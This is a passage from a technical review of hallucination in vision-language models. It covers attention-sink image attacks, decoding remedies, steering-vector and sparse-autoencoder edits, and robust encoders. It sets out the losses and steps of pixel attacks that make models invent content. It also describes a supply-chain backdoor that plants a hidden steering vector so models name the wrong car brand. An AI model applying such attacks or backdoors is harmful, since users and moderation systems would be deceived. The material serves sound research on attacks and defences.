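The gain on POPE is large, but much of it may have little to do with invented objects. If the score is accuracy, errors on the 3,000 questions fell from 339 to 204. On the same split, the 17 models tested by Neuhaus and Hein made between 10 and 107 false reports each. Jayakumar and Thilak counted 43 for LLaVA-1.5, along with 309 missed objects. Unless Qwen2.5-VL initially made more false reports than any of these models, eliminating every false report would remove fewer than 135 errors, so at least some of the improvement must come from confirming real objects that the model used to miss.

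The researchers also tried several training configurations and kept the one that scored best on POPE, and selecting a configuration this way tends to exaggerate the gain. According to *SAVAA* (2026), the newer Qwen3-VL-8B averages 93.2% accuracy on the random splits of three datasets without such training.

CHAIR measures invented objects more directly, but it provides little evidence here. The test used 1,000 short captions, and the drop in CHAIR_s means that the number containing invented objects fell from about 38 to 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

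DASH-B, which uses unaltered but difficult photographs, would be a better test. Fine-tuning PaliGemma on DASH's photographs raised its DASH-B accuracy by 11.6 points but lowered its POPE score from 87.2% to 86.4%, so a change in POPE score is evidently a poor measure of resistance to misleading photographs. The GHOST paper reports neither a DASH-B result for the model trained on GHOST's images nor whether GHOST could still mislead that model with new edits.

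Later training methods try to control more closely how the "Yes" and "No" images differ. *DreamRealm* (2026) starts from a model's false answer and edits the image just enough to make the answer true, then trains the model to match each answer to the right image. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) trains on pairs of images that differ only by a faint adversarial perturbation, so neither contains a visible cue that the other lacks. It aims to reduce ordinary object hallucination, assuming that induced changes and natural errors disturb the same visual features.

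## Using the attention pattern that accompanies ordinary hallucination

In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang and colleagues make a VLM hallucinate more but do not choose what it hallucinates. They alter an image to produce more attention sinks, which are tokens that receive heavy attention. In ordinary descriptions, hallucinated content tends to come after these tokens. If sinks cause ordinary hallucinations, the attack exploits the same failure that occurs on unaltered photographs. The attack raises hallucination rates, usually by less than ten percentage points, but the evidence that sinks are the cause is weak.

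### What an attention sink is

An attention map is a table of a language model's attention weights, with a row for each token and a column for each earlier token it can attend to. A sink appears as a column of high values because many successive tokens attend to it strongly. In LLaVA-1.5's answers, up to 73.5% of the sinks are tokens with little meaning of their own, such as punctuation marks and articles.

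The softmax function may partly explain why sinks exist. The weights in each row have to add up to 1 even when no earlier token is useful, so the surplus weight often goes to the first tokens of a text, which are available at every later step. Wang and colleagues focus more on sinks that form in the middle of an answer.

### From training answers to invented objects

LLaVA, Shikra and InstructBLIP all learned from LLaVA-Instruct-150k, a collection of answers that GPT-4 wrote from captions and object positions. Many of these answers first describe the image and then add a summary, trivial details or loose associations. One explains that some zebras live in a zoo, then discusses the role of zoos in education and conservation.

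Wang and colleagues measured this drift with CLIPScore, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and a sentence. The score dropped after the first few sentences in both datasets, LLaVA-Instruct-150k and ALLaVA-4V. Models seem to copy the pattern, since descriptions by InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 showed a similar drop.

The average CLIPScore was clearly lower after a sink than before it, so the researchers infer that sinks appear where an answer starts to depart from the image. The internal vectors of sinks were also more similar to the average vector of the image and question tokens than the vectors of other generated tokens were. The researchers propose that a sink holds a rough summary of the input and that later words are based on this summary instead of the image. Because the summary is incomplete and partly wrong, they argue, the model invents things.

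The first half of the argument is plausible, although CLIPScore measures relevance, not truth, so a sentence about a lively atmosphere can score low without being false. The evidence for the turning point is weaker. If four sentences score 0.30, 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22, the average is lower after any dividing point than before it. A drop after sinks is therefore weak evidence of a turning point unless it is larger than the drop after other tokens at similar positions.

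### The two losses

The attack can't know in advance which token will become a sink, so it picks a candidate at every step. The model describes the current image, and the attack selects the generated token whose internal vector is most similar to the average vector of the image and question tokens. If that token is at position k, the first loss is a cross-entropy that amounts to

L_attn = −(1/M) Σ_i log a_i,k

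Here a_i,k is the attention weight from token i to token k, and i runs over the M tokens from k onwards. A later token adds 3.0 to the sum if 5% of its attention is on the candidate, but only 0.7 if 50% is. Minimizing the loss therefore turns the candidate into a sink.

The second loss concerns what the candidate contains:

L_emb = max(0, σ − cos(h_k, h_input))

The vector h_k belongs to the candidate, h_input is the average vector of the input, and σ is a threshold set for each model. With a threshold of 0.6, a similarity of 0.45 gives a loss of 0.15, and any similarity of at least 0.6 gives a loss of 0. The researchers use a threshold because they want the candidate to absorb only part of the input's information. They expect this information to mislead the model solely because of the argument about training data, since nothing in the formula makes the information false.

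The attack sums the two losses and updates the pixels for 30 steps. It measures both losses in the second- or third-to-last layer of the language model, where an attention pattern can affect the next word only through the last few layers. The altered pixels also affect every earlier layer, so the extra hallucinations may not come from the sink.

### How much the attack adds

The main test used HalluBench, a set of photographs with detailed annotations. GPT-4 compared each sentence of a model's description with the annotations. The table gives the share of sentences that contained a hallucination, followed by the share of hallucinated words. The models generated text with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step.

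| Model | Unaltered | 2/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9% / 64.9% | 64.9% / 68.2% | 68.4% / 70.8% | 66.8% / 69.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% / 71.7% | 60.3% / 68.2% | 62.4% / 75.7% | 65.1% / 75.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% / 62.8% | 61.4% / 65.0% | 61.0% / 67.1% | 64.6% / 68.0% |
| Shikra | 53.0% / 53.2% | 56.0% / 57.9% | 57.9% / 58.3% | 56.3% / 59.1% |

The highest rate in the table is 75.7% of words, for LLaVA-1.5, only 4 points above the same model's 71.7% on unaltered photographs. The largest increases in the table are 6.5 points for sentences and 6.0 for words. The paper highlights increases of 10.90 and 12.74 points from a transfer test, in which Shikra described images altered using LLaVA-1.5. Shikra's rates rose to 63.9% of sentences and 65.9% of words.

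Random noise of the same strength, used as a control, had a surprisingly large effect. It raised MiniGPT-4's sentence rate by up to 5.2 points, compared with 6.5 for the attack, and InstructBLIP's word rate by up to 5.3 points, compared with 5.9. The attack's advantage is clearer when the models generate text in other ways. When they chose each word at random from the most probable ones, noise raised the sentence rate by at most 1.8 points, while the attack raised it by 6.9 to 8.7 points. The attack evidently has a real effect, though some individual figures in the table may be mostly due to chance.

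Two human experts also found an increase, but a smaller one. For LLaVA-1.5 at 8/255, the sentence rate rose by 5.1 points in their judgement and 7.9 points in GPT-4's.

The answers stayed fluent, according to GPT-4's ratings, and did not become much longer. InstructBLIP's descriptions grew from 76 to 80 words at 8/255, and LLaVA-1.5's shrank from 116 to 104. A user would have little reason to suspect a problem.

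Two commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also hallucinated more on the altered images. The share of hallucinated words rose by 3.4 points on one and 5.3 on the other. Noise alone caused changes of that size on some open models, so this is weak evidence of transfer.

### OPERA, VCD and other mitigations

Wang and colleagues tested five existing remedies of three kinds. Two of the remedies, OPERA and VCD, change how the model chooses words. OPERA targets sinks directly. According to *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), it penalizes continuations that depend too heavily on a few summary tokens, and can go back to an earlier token to choose a different one.

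VCD runs the model on both the image and a noisy copy, then favours words that depend on the clear version. In its usual form, the new score is

(1 + α) × score with image − α × score with noisy copy

With α = 1, a "microwave" that scores 2.0 with the image and 2.5 with the noisy copy gets a final score of 1.5, while a "refrigerator" that scores 2.0 and 0.5 gets 3.5. The microwave's final score is lower because its original score didn't depend on a clear picture.

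The other remedies either train the model further or correct its output afterwards. Less is More trains a model to end its answer in time, LRV-Instruction trains it to recognize false premises, and LURE uses a second model to revise the finished text. The table gives the share of sentences that contain a hallucination.

| Model and remedy | Kind | Unaltered | 2/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
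| LLaVA-1.5, OPERA | Decoding | 50.3% | 53.5% | 52.3% | 55.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VCD | Decoding | 51.4% | 54.5% | 57.7% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Less is More | Retraining | 43.7% | 46.2% | 47.7% | 52.8% |
| MiniGPT-4, OPERA | Decoding | 43.7% | 57.1% | 60.8% | 59.0% |
| MiniGPT-4, LRV-Instruction | Retraining | 67.2% | 69.7% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| MiniGPT-4, LURE | Correction | 48.6% | 58.2% | 59.4% | 60.0% |

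Hallucination rose under every remedy, most of all under OPERA on MiniGPT-4, where it rose by 17.1 points for sentences and 18.0 points for words at 5/255. Wang and colleagues suggest that OPERA fails because its designers considered only naturally occurring sinks.

The decoding remedies were not very strong to begin with. LLaVA-1.5 did better with greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable word each time, than with either remedy. Its sentence rate under greedy decoding was 45.2% on unaltered photographs and 53.0% at 8/255. Other studies found similar weaknesses on ordinary images. *KVSmooth* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured CHAIR_S, the share of captions with an invented object, using greedy decoding as the baseline.

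| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 41.8% | 31.8% | 61.4% |
| OPERA | 44.2% | 27.4% | 68.0% |
| VCD | 56.0% | 31.0% | 61.6% |

OPERA helped only MiniGPT-4, and VCD hardly helped at all. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) attributes the improvement that VCD and related methods show in free descriptions to their additional step of discarding improbable words, which brings random sampling closer to greedy decoding. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already called VCD's gains on POPE misleading, and *CONCOR* (2026) found that a stronger tendency to answer "yes" can produce comparable gains. VCD's failure under attack is therefore weak evidence about whether induced hallucinations need a different remedy from natural ones.

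### Do sinks cause ordinary hallucinations?

*Mirage in the Eyes* tested a possible defence that stopped the answer just before a sink appeared. If invented content mainly follows sinks, the remaining text should be much more accurate. For MiniGPT-4 on unaltered images, however, the share of hallucinated words fell only from 56.0% to 53.7%. It fell further for InstructBLIP, from 77.3% to 52.6%, but its descriptions also shrank from 103 words to 47, and errors are generally more common late in a description.

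Under the same rule, the attack still raised InstructBLIP's rate from 52.6% to 70.0% at 8/255. Unless the detector missed many sinks, the attack caused those errors in text that came before any sink. One of the paper's examples is consistent with this. As the attack progressed, LLaVA-1.5 changed its description of a man eating cereal to begin "The image features a woman", an error that comes before the first punctuation mark.

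Shukla and Kira (2026), in *SAGE*, report support for the link: 88.4% of hallucination errors occur within five tokens after a sink. They define sinks by a fixed list of punctuation marks and conjunctions, not by measured attention. If such a token appears once every ten tokens, the five positions after each one cover half the text. Objects in a list also tend to follow commas and "and", whether or not they are in the image. The 88.4% would be informative only if compared with the share for correctly described objects.

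The SAGE intervention is better evidence. It checks and adjusts the model's attention to the image after each listed token. On LLaVA-1.5, this gave a CHAIR_S of 21.3%, compared with 39.4% when the adjustment came every ten tokens. Punctuation is evidently a good place to intervene, but perhaps only because the model is about to introduce something new.

Jiang and colleagues come closer to a causal test. They measure how evenly each token spreads its attention over the preceding text, because tokens that spread it widely tend to become sinks. For hallucinated objects, this measure had only a weak positive correlation with the object's rank among possible next words. They nevertheless call the relation causal. Their method, KVSmooth, blends each token's stored vectors with those of the previous token, and blends sink-like tokens more heavily. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 41.8% to 18.2%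 and slightly raised its F1 score. Blending every token equally lowered CHAIR_S only to 36.2%.

The adaptive part clearly helps, but KVSmooth also alters tokens that aren't sinks. With the settings for LLaVA-1.5, even the least sink-like token keeps only 30% of its own stored vectors. KVSmooth shows that steadier internal states reduce hallucination, but sinks may be only part of the reason.

A large attention weight also doesn't guarantee much influence, because the token's value vector matters too. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on sinks among the image tokens. In four models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the resulting output. Editing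 the vectors that make these tokens attract attention removed the sinks and changed accuracy by at most three points.

The freed attention went back to a sink in the text, not to the object in question. When the researchers forced it onto the image, accuracy didn't improve, which counts against the idea that sinks do harm by diverting attention from the image. The exception was Gemma-4, whose image sinks carry ordinary amounts of information and whose answers changed more when the researchers removed them. These results don't settle what sinks in a written answer do, because the researchers edited image tokens and mostly asked short questions. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes a similar disagreement in the literature over whether sinks carry meaningful content or are purely structural.

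In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation for why errors come late. They argue that a model generates text to keep its answer coherent and complete, and starts inventing when it runs out of things it recognizes. They tested three VLMs on 500 COCO photographs. Cropping a photograph to about a third of its area made invented objects appear earlier in the answer, as did adding two sentences of description to the prompt and asking for other details. Adding more description made them appear earlier still.

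Sinks could be a by-product of the process that produces hallucinations rather than a cause of them. A full stop often comes where the model has finished describing one object and has to move on to another, so it may attract attention just before the model invents something. This account also fits the training data, which trains models to keep writing after the main description is done. To test whether sinks cause hallucinations, researchers could suppress a single sink in an ordinary caption, leave the preceding words unchanged, and check whether the next invented object disappears more often than when they suppress a neighbouring token.

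### Compared with attacks on the encoder

Attacks such as TokRA target the vectors that the language model receives, while *Mirage in the Eyes* targets the language model's internal processing as it writes. Both change pixels, so they must act through the visual tokens. In the beam-search tests, images altered using any of the four open models transferred best, measured by sentence rate, to the other model with the same type of encoder. Some of the margins were small, but the pattern suggests that *Mirage in the Eyes* works partly by disturbing the encoder's output. If so, a defence that restores the visual tokens might stop it more reliably than a decoding rule aimed at sinks.

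Attacking through the answer also demands more than attacking the encoder, because it requires the whole model and a new description at every step. It had a modest effect on other questions, with accuracy on OK-VQA, a test of general questions about photographs, falling by at most nine points and sometimes rising. The scores are consistent with a test of only about 100 questions, so changes of a few points may be due to chance. By comparison, PA-Attack, an untargeted encoder attack, cut LLaVA-1.5's F1 on POPE by more than half at 2/255, although that test rewards a model for finding real objects.

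Because neither loss specifies an object, what the model invents depends on the picture and the model's learned associations. InstructBLIP described a dog catching a frisbee in a swimming pool as being in a crowded stadium. LLaVA-1.5 described a nonexistent person at the foot of a clock tower. Models also invent plausible details like these for unaltered photographs, and such errors would be enough for an attacker who only wants to make a captioning system unreliable.

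An attacker who wants a moderation system to report a weapon needs a loss that specifies the weapon, through a target image or a target text. The loss can also include an attention term, as in the Attention Hijacking attack by Wang, Liu and colleagues, which combines one with a fixed false answer. Choosing the object also makes success much easier to measure, because errors caused by an untargeted attack have to be distinguished from the model's ordinary errors, and about half the sentences in its descriptions may already be wrong.

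## Adding or removing an object inside the model

A pixel attack changes every patch vector and everything later layers compute from them, so it is hard to tell which change put a false object in the model's answer. Researchers can test causes more directly by keeping the image the same and editing the hidden vectors that pass from one layer to the next. If a cat appears in the answer after a single known change to those vectors, that change caused it. Such edits have removed invented objects from captions and made models output the wrong car brand, but they have not yet shown where natural hallucinations start.

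### Steering vectors

The usual edit adds a steering vector:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is a hidden vector at some layer, v is a vector representing a concept, and λ sets the strength. A positive λ pushes the model towards the concept and a negative λ pushes it away. To find v, researchers often average the hidden vectors for inputs with the concept and subtract the average for inputs without it. Many studies use the same v for every input, according to *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026).

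Suppose the first number in a vector measures evidence of an indoor scene and the second measures evidence of a cat. If photographs with a cat average (3, 5) and photographs without one average (2, 1), then v = (1, 4). For an empty lawn at (0, 1), λ = 1 gives (1, 5), which has as much evidence of a cat as a typical cat photograph. With λ = 3 the result is (3, 13), which is far outside the range photographs produce, and the later layers may not be able to use it. With λ = −1, a cat photograph at (3, 5) moves to (2, 1).

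The 1 in v is a side effect. Cats are often indoors, so adding v also makes the lawn look slightly more like a room to the model. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which vectors derived by randomly disturbing the image also capture changes in how the model writes. Closely matched inputs help reduce these side effects. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), for example, compares ordinary pictures with copies that differ in only one attribute, such as a banana recoloured blue.

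### Reading objects from the image tokens

*Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) applies the logit lens, which converts hidden vectors into word probabilities, to the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. It defines the model's internal confidence in an object as the highest probability the object's name reaches at any image token in any layer of the language model.

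In one example, LLaVA described a man and a girl on a horse, then added a bench and a dining table in the background. Its internal confidence was 96% for "horse", 30% for "girl" and 2% for "dining table".

Real objects tend to have higher confidence than invented ones, but the two groups overlap considerably. Given one real and one invented object from a model's captions, the real one has the higher confidence about 68% of the time for LLaVA and 83% for InstructBLIP. Comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the words as they wrote them gives 47% and 55%, which is close to chance. Some of the overlap comes from vocabulary, because an image token may give a high probability to "skier" or "doctor" and therefore a low one to "person".

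### Subtracting an object

Jiang and colleagues then removed objects with an edit called ProjectAway. They ran the object's name through the language model to get a text vector t, and changed each image token k that pointed partly in the same direction:

k′ = k − α (k·t / ‖t‖²) t

This is steering with a negative strength that adapts to each token. If k = (3, 2) and t = (0, 1), setting α to 1 erases the object's component exactly, giving (3, 0). For LLaVA the researchers used α = 3.5, which gives (3, −5), so the edit also adds evidence against the object.

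They tested the edit on 5,000 COCO photographs. The percentages in the table come from removing one object at a time, and the counts come from removing all the invented objects in a caption at once.

| Model | Invented objects removed | Real objects removed | Invented objects before | Invented objects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 83.3% | 16.2% | 4,545 | 2,672 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.0% | 6.9% | 4,372 | 3,348 |

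The edit changes only image tokens, so most of these invented objects must have depended on those tokens in some way. In LLaVA, the image tokens come before the question and the caption, so neither can have influenced them. This is evidence that the words the model has already written don't fully explain such errors. The language model could still contribute to them, because its layers could add information about a microwave to the image tokens of a kitchen before the model writes anything.

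Jiang and colleagues conclude that invented objects are easier to remove because the image tokens represent them more weakly. Another possibility is that invented objects tend to disappear whenever something disturbs the caption. Subtracting the vector of an unrelated word would show how often that happens.

The counts in the table fell much less than you would expect from the removal rates. When the researchers tried to remove all of LLaVA's invented objects together, 72.8% disappeared, leaving about 1,190. But the new captions contained 3,348 invented objects, so roughly 2,160 must have been new. In one example, the edit removed the chairs and car from a caption about four men with frisbees, but several backpacks appeared. The edit removes particular objects but leaves the model's tendency to invent others largely intact.

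Stronger edits eventually made the captions nonsensical. InstructBLIP was especially sensitive, and at most combinations of layers the edit also cost it real objects.

### Adding an object

Jiang and colleagues suggest that adding the text vector instead of subtracting it could insert an object, but they did not test this. Other researchers have inserted concepts with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite a hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

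h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + b

Ideally, each direction w stands for one concept and its coefficient f gives the amount present. Raising one coefficient therefore has the same effect as adding a steering vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) placed a sparse autoencoder after LLaVA's vision encoder and, by raising the right coefficient, made the model respond as though the image contained a panda. In other examples, polka dots, a shipwreck and a rainbow appeared in titles for scientific articles. These examples are weaker evidence of hallucination because a title doesn't assert that anything is in the picture.

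One direction may not cover a whole concept. In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by a first, so that the directions for "truck" and "jeep" can be grouped under "vehicle". They report that steering whole groups of directions is an effective way to change a model's output.

Adding an object seems to be riskier than removing one, much as adding was harder in attacks on the encoder. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) built a VLM around an encoder with sparse features and changed "dog" to "cat" in the VLM's text. Suppressing a concept's strongest features removed the concept from the output. Boosting a new concept's features steered the output towards it but could also corrupt the model.

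Removing an object can cause the model to hallucinate a different one. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed "cat" from selected patches of a picture of a cat on a couch, and the model described a person sitting there. Removing "bird" from another picture led it to report a fish hanging from a tree branch. The model could have guessed the person from the rest of the scene, but that doesn't explain the fish. Both examples used a DINOv2 encoder. The same local edit didn't work with CLIP, perhaps because CLIP's final patch features mix in so much of the surrounding scene.

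### A false brand and the strength of the push

The most detailed measurements of adding something false come from *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, a security study published in July 2026. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) consider a supplier who distributes a VLM containing a hidden steering vector. The user's photographs are unaltered.

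In one experiment, the vector was the average for 50 photographs of BMWs minus the average for 50 photographs of other cars. The researchers then showed the models 7,517 photographs of cars that were not BMWs and asked for the brand. An answer counted as a success if it contained "BMW" and not the real brand.

| Strength λ | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 0.65% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 33.8% |
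| 3 | 88.1% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

LLaVA's rate collapses at λ = 4 because the push disrupts its ability to generate text. Qwen3-VL's text is also incoherent at that strength, but it still contains "BMW", which is enough to meet the criterion. The 100% is therefore not an improvement on the 99.1%.

A strength of λ = 1 moves the average photograph of another car to the position of the average BMW. This fooled LLaVA in most cases but almost never fooled Qwen3-VL, probably because a shifted photograph of an Audi still contains evidence of an Audi. Qwen3-VL reliably named the wrong brand only at λ = 3, which is three times the distance between the two averages. That result shows how the last layers respond to an extreme input, but it is weak evidence about what happens when the model mistakes a brand on its own. The table also doesn't prove that Qwen3-VL is the more robust model, because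 Briglia and colleagues tested only one vector at one layer in each.

They chose late layers, 28 in LLaVA and 32 in Qwen3-VL, so that the vector would change the brand without disturbing the model's perception of the car. The edit resembles an output-space attack more than it does TokRA, in that it puts a false name into the answer while the earlier layers still represent the real car.

### Separate vectors for priors and misleading prompts

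Some researchers look for a direction that represents hallucination in general, regardless of the object. *Revis* (2026) treats hallucination as a drift from a factual internal state to a hallucinated one, and steers the model against that drift. *SHARP* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) looks for separate directions for two causes of hallucination, language priors and misleading prompts.

They used questions from a dataset called HaloQuest. Some of its questions cannot be answered from the picture, so a model that answers anyway is probably relying on its priors. Others contain a false assumption, such as a question about the colour of a hat when nobody is wearing one. For each kind of question, GPT-4o-mini marked the model's answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers then took the average hidden vector just before correct answers and subtracted the average just before incorrect ones.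 The method adds both of the resulting vectors at layer 10:

h′ = h + α (β v_prior + (1 − β) v_prompt)

Here α is the overall strength and β sets the balance between the two.

Simple classifiers could use the hidden vectors to tell correct from incorrect answers, with the separation levelling off at around layers 10 to 15. They could also tell the two kinds of incorrect answer apart, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the model represents the cause of its error. But the two kinds of error came from different kinds of question, so the classifier may only have detected the type of question. If it can separate correct answers by question type just as well, its success with the errors is not evidence that the model represents their causes.

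The steering results don't separate the causes cleanly either. On POPE's adversarial split, each vector alone improved Qwen-VL, and mixing them with β near 0.4 worked best. The two vectors may therefore share a component that helps with visual questions in general.

On the same split, the method raised accuracy by 1.0 points for LLaVA-1.5, 1.8 for Qwen-VL and 3.3 for LLaVA-NeXT. LLaVA-NeXT's gain came from recognizing more real objects, not from hallucinating less. Its recall rose from 72.9% to 82.9%, while its precision fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. On 3,000 questions, it found about 150 more real objects but also reported about 50 more absent ones. In free descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 52.8% to 34.8%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 77.3% to 59.7%. Wu and colleagues say the method doesn't sacrifice output quality.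 This claim fits LLaVA-NeXT's captions better, since they had slightly fewer hallucinations and slightly higher recall.

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) examined hallucinations that occur when the prompt conflicts with the image. It identified attention heads that drive hallucination and heads that resist it, then tested five models on 500 new cases. Disabling the driving heads reduced hallucination, disabling the resisting heads increased it, and disabling random heads made little difference.

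### One direction or many

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single direction can account for invented objects. They used activation patching on five VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B. They ran each model normally, ran it again with heavy noise on the visual tokens, and then restored the normal output of one component in the noisy run. The resulting change in the scores for "Yes" and "No" shows how much that component matters.

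On POPE's adversarial questions, some components mattered more when the model correctly denied an absent object, and others mattered more when it hallucinated. The researchers found between 6 and 30 components of the second kind in each model. Scaling down their outputs, usually to a quarter or a half, reduced false reports by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. Scaling down the same number of randomly chosen components tended to increase false reports slightly. The 40% reduction was in LLaVA-1.6, whose rate fell from 5.0% to 3.0% on a test of 400 questions. This difference of at most eight answers could be due to chance.

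Liu and colleagues then tried to remove hallucinations along one fixed direction in the same components. Subtracting the average difference between hallucinated and correct cases did not reduce hallucinations in any of the three models they tested. A direction learned by a classifier helped, but less than scaling did. The best single direction captured only 45% to 69% of the variation in the hallucination signal. This is the strongest evidence here that natural hallucinations do not all lie along one line. It doesn't rule out a direction for each object, such as the text vectors that ProjectAway subtracts.

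A direction can still influence hallucination without explaining most of it. *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) found a "faithful" direction that reduced hallucinations and a "hallucinatory" one that could make them worse. *Mitigating Entangled Steering* learns a change to the visual tokens that induces a hallucination-prone state, then uses that state to work out a correction for ordinary errors.

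The patching results also bear on whether these errors begin in vision or in language. On questions where the model had hallucinated, restoring a component that normally supports correct answers pushed it towards the false "Yes". Liu and colleagues infer that language priors have taken over these components. But the normal and noisy runs used the same question and differed only in the visual tokens, so the effect of restoring the component must have depended on the picture. Misleading visual evidence would explain the result at least as well.

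*Beyond Language Priors* supports a visual cause with a different intervention. It degraded the visual input to LLaVA-1.5 by adding noise, shrinking the image to 112 by 112 pixels and substituting a weaker CLIP encoder. From the effect on POPE, it concludes that poor visual features cause object hallucination. The experiment shows that poor features can cause such errors, but not how many errors on clear photographs they cause.

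### What a shared direction would prove

Suppose researchers found a direction for "cat" that made a model report a cat on an empty lawn when added, and stopped it from reporting nonexistent cats in ordinary photographs when subtracted. This would show that the later layers use the direction as evidence of a cat, and limiting it might help defend against both attacks and natural errors.

Even if removing a direction stopped the model from reporting cats that aren't there, that wouldn't show that its natural errors arise along that direction. Every report of a cat, true or false, depends on whatever makes the model write "cat". If the direction is part of that mechanism, removing it would suppress false reports regardless of what caused them.

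Subtraction can also cancel an error that came from somewhere else. Suppose a model reports a cat whenever x + y is greater than 3, where x is evidence from the animal's shape and y is evidence from the scene. On a photograph of an empty sofa, x is correctly 1, but a strong association between sofas and cats raises y from 1 to 3, so the total is 4 and the model reports a cat. Lowering x by 2 brings the total to 2 and removes the false report, although x was already correct. ProjectAway could work this way in LLaVA, because at α = 3.5 it pushes the image tokens well past the point where the object's component is zero.

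A better test would compare unedited photographs in which a model wrongly reports a cat with similar ones in which it doesn't, and measure how far apart the two sets' vectors lie along the "cat" direction. If a shift in that direction causes the errors, moving the misleading pictures' vectors back by the same distance should remove most of the errors, while an equally large shift in an unrelated direction should not. The same measurement on images altered by TokRA would show whether the attack moves the vectors in the same direction and by a similar amount.

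## Which defences and detectors work on induced and on natural hallucinations

If induced and natural hallucinations share a cause, a remedy for one should often help with the other, but few studies test a remedy on both. The clearest comparison comes from two studies of vision encoders trained to resist attacks. These encoders made LLaVA much harder to manipulate, but all scored lower than the original encoder on POPE, a yes-or-no test for natural object hallucination.

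### Training an encoder to resist small changes

Adversarial training makes an encoder less sensitive to faint changes in a photograph. At each step, it searches for the most damaging one, then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the damage.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced a version called FARE, which minimizes

L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²

Here φ_orig is the original CLIP encoder, φ is the encoder being trained, and the maximum is over all images z within the perturbation budget of photograph x. Suppose CLIP gives a picture of a dog the vector (4, 0), and the worst permitted change to the image moves the vector to (1, 3). The loss is 9 + 9 = 18. If, after training, the worst change moves the vector only to (3.5, 0.5), the loss falls to 0.5 and the vector still mostly indicates a dog.

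Because the loss compares the new vectors with CLIP's own, the new encoder can replace CLIP in an existing VLM without retraining the language model. Training it took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. An earlier method, TeCoA, instead trains the encoder to put altered photographs into the right ImageNet category, which can move the vectors to places the language model hasn't learned to interpret.

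The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5. The caption scores measure agreement with human captions of COCO photographs, and the attack is designed only to make the captions worse.

| Encoder (training budget) | Captions, unaltered | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | POPE, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 84.5 |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 80.8 |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 76.3 |
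| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 72.2 |

The encoders did even better against attacks that force a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six sentences on 25 images each. The attack succeeded every time with the original CLIP at both budgets. It never succeeded with FARE trained at 4/255, although after 150 failures the true success rate could still be up to about 2%.

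Schlarmann and colleagues' claim that FARE lowers LLaVA's hallucination rate is true only in comparison with TeCoA. Compared with the original CLIP, FARE lowered the POPE F1 score by 3.7 points, and its more robust version lowered it by 8.2. F1 doesn't show whether the model invented more objects or missed more real ones. One plausible reason for the drop is that an encoder trained to ignore faint changes also becomes less sensitive to small differences that matter.

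### Robust encoders built from scratch

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that staying close to CLIP's original vectors limits how robust an encoder can become. They used AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder of the same size that had adversarial training on captioned web images from the start, and trained LLaVA-1.5 around it. In a second version, they also trained the projector and the language model on altered images:

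min over θ of max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, question, answer)

The loss L measures how unlikely the model is to give the correct answer. An attacker chooses the perturbation δ to raise L, and training then adjusts the weights θ to lower it.

| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack | POPE, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 86.4 |
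| FARE (4/255) | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 | 77.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 83.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training of the rest | 112.8 | 102.5 | 84.1 | 56.2 | 84.8 |

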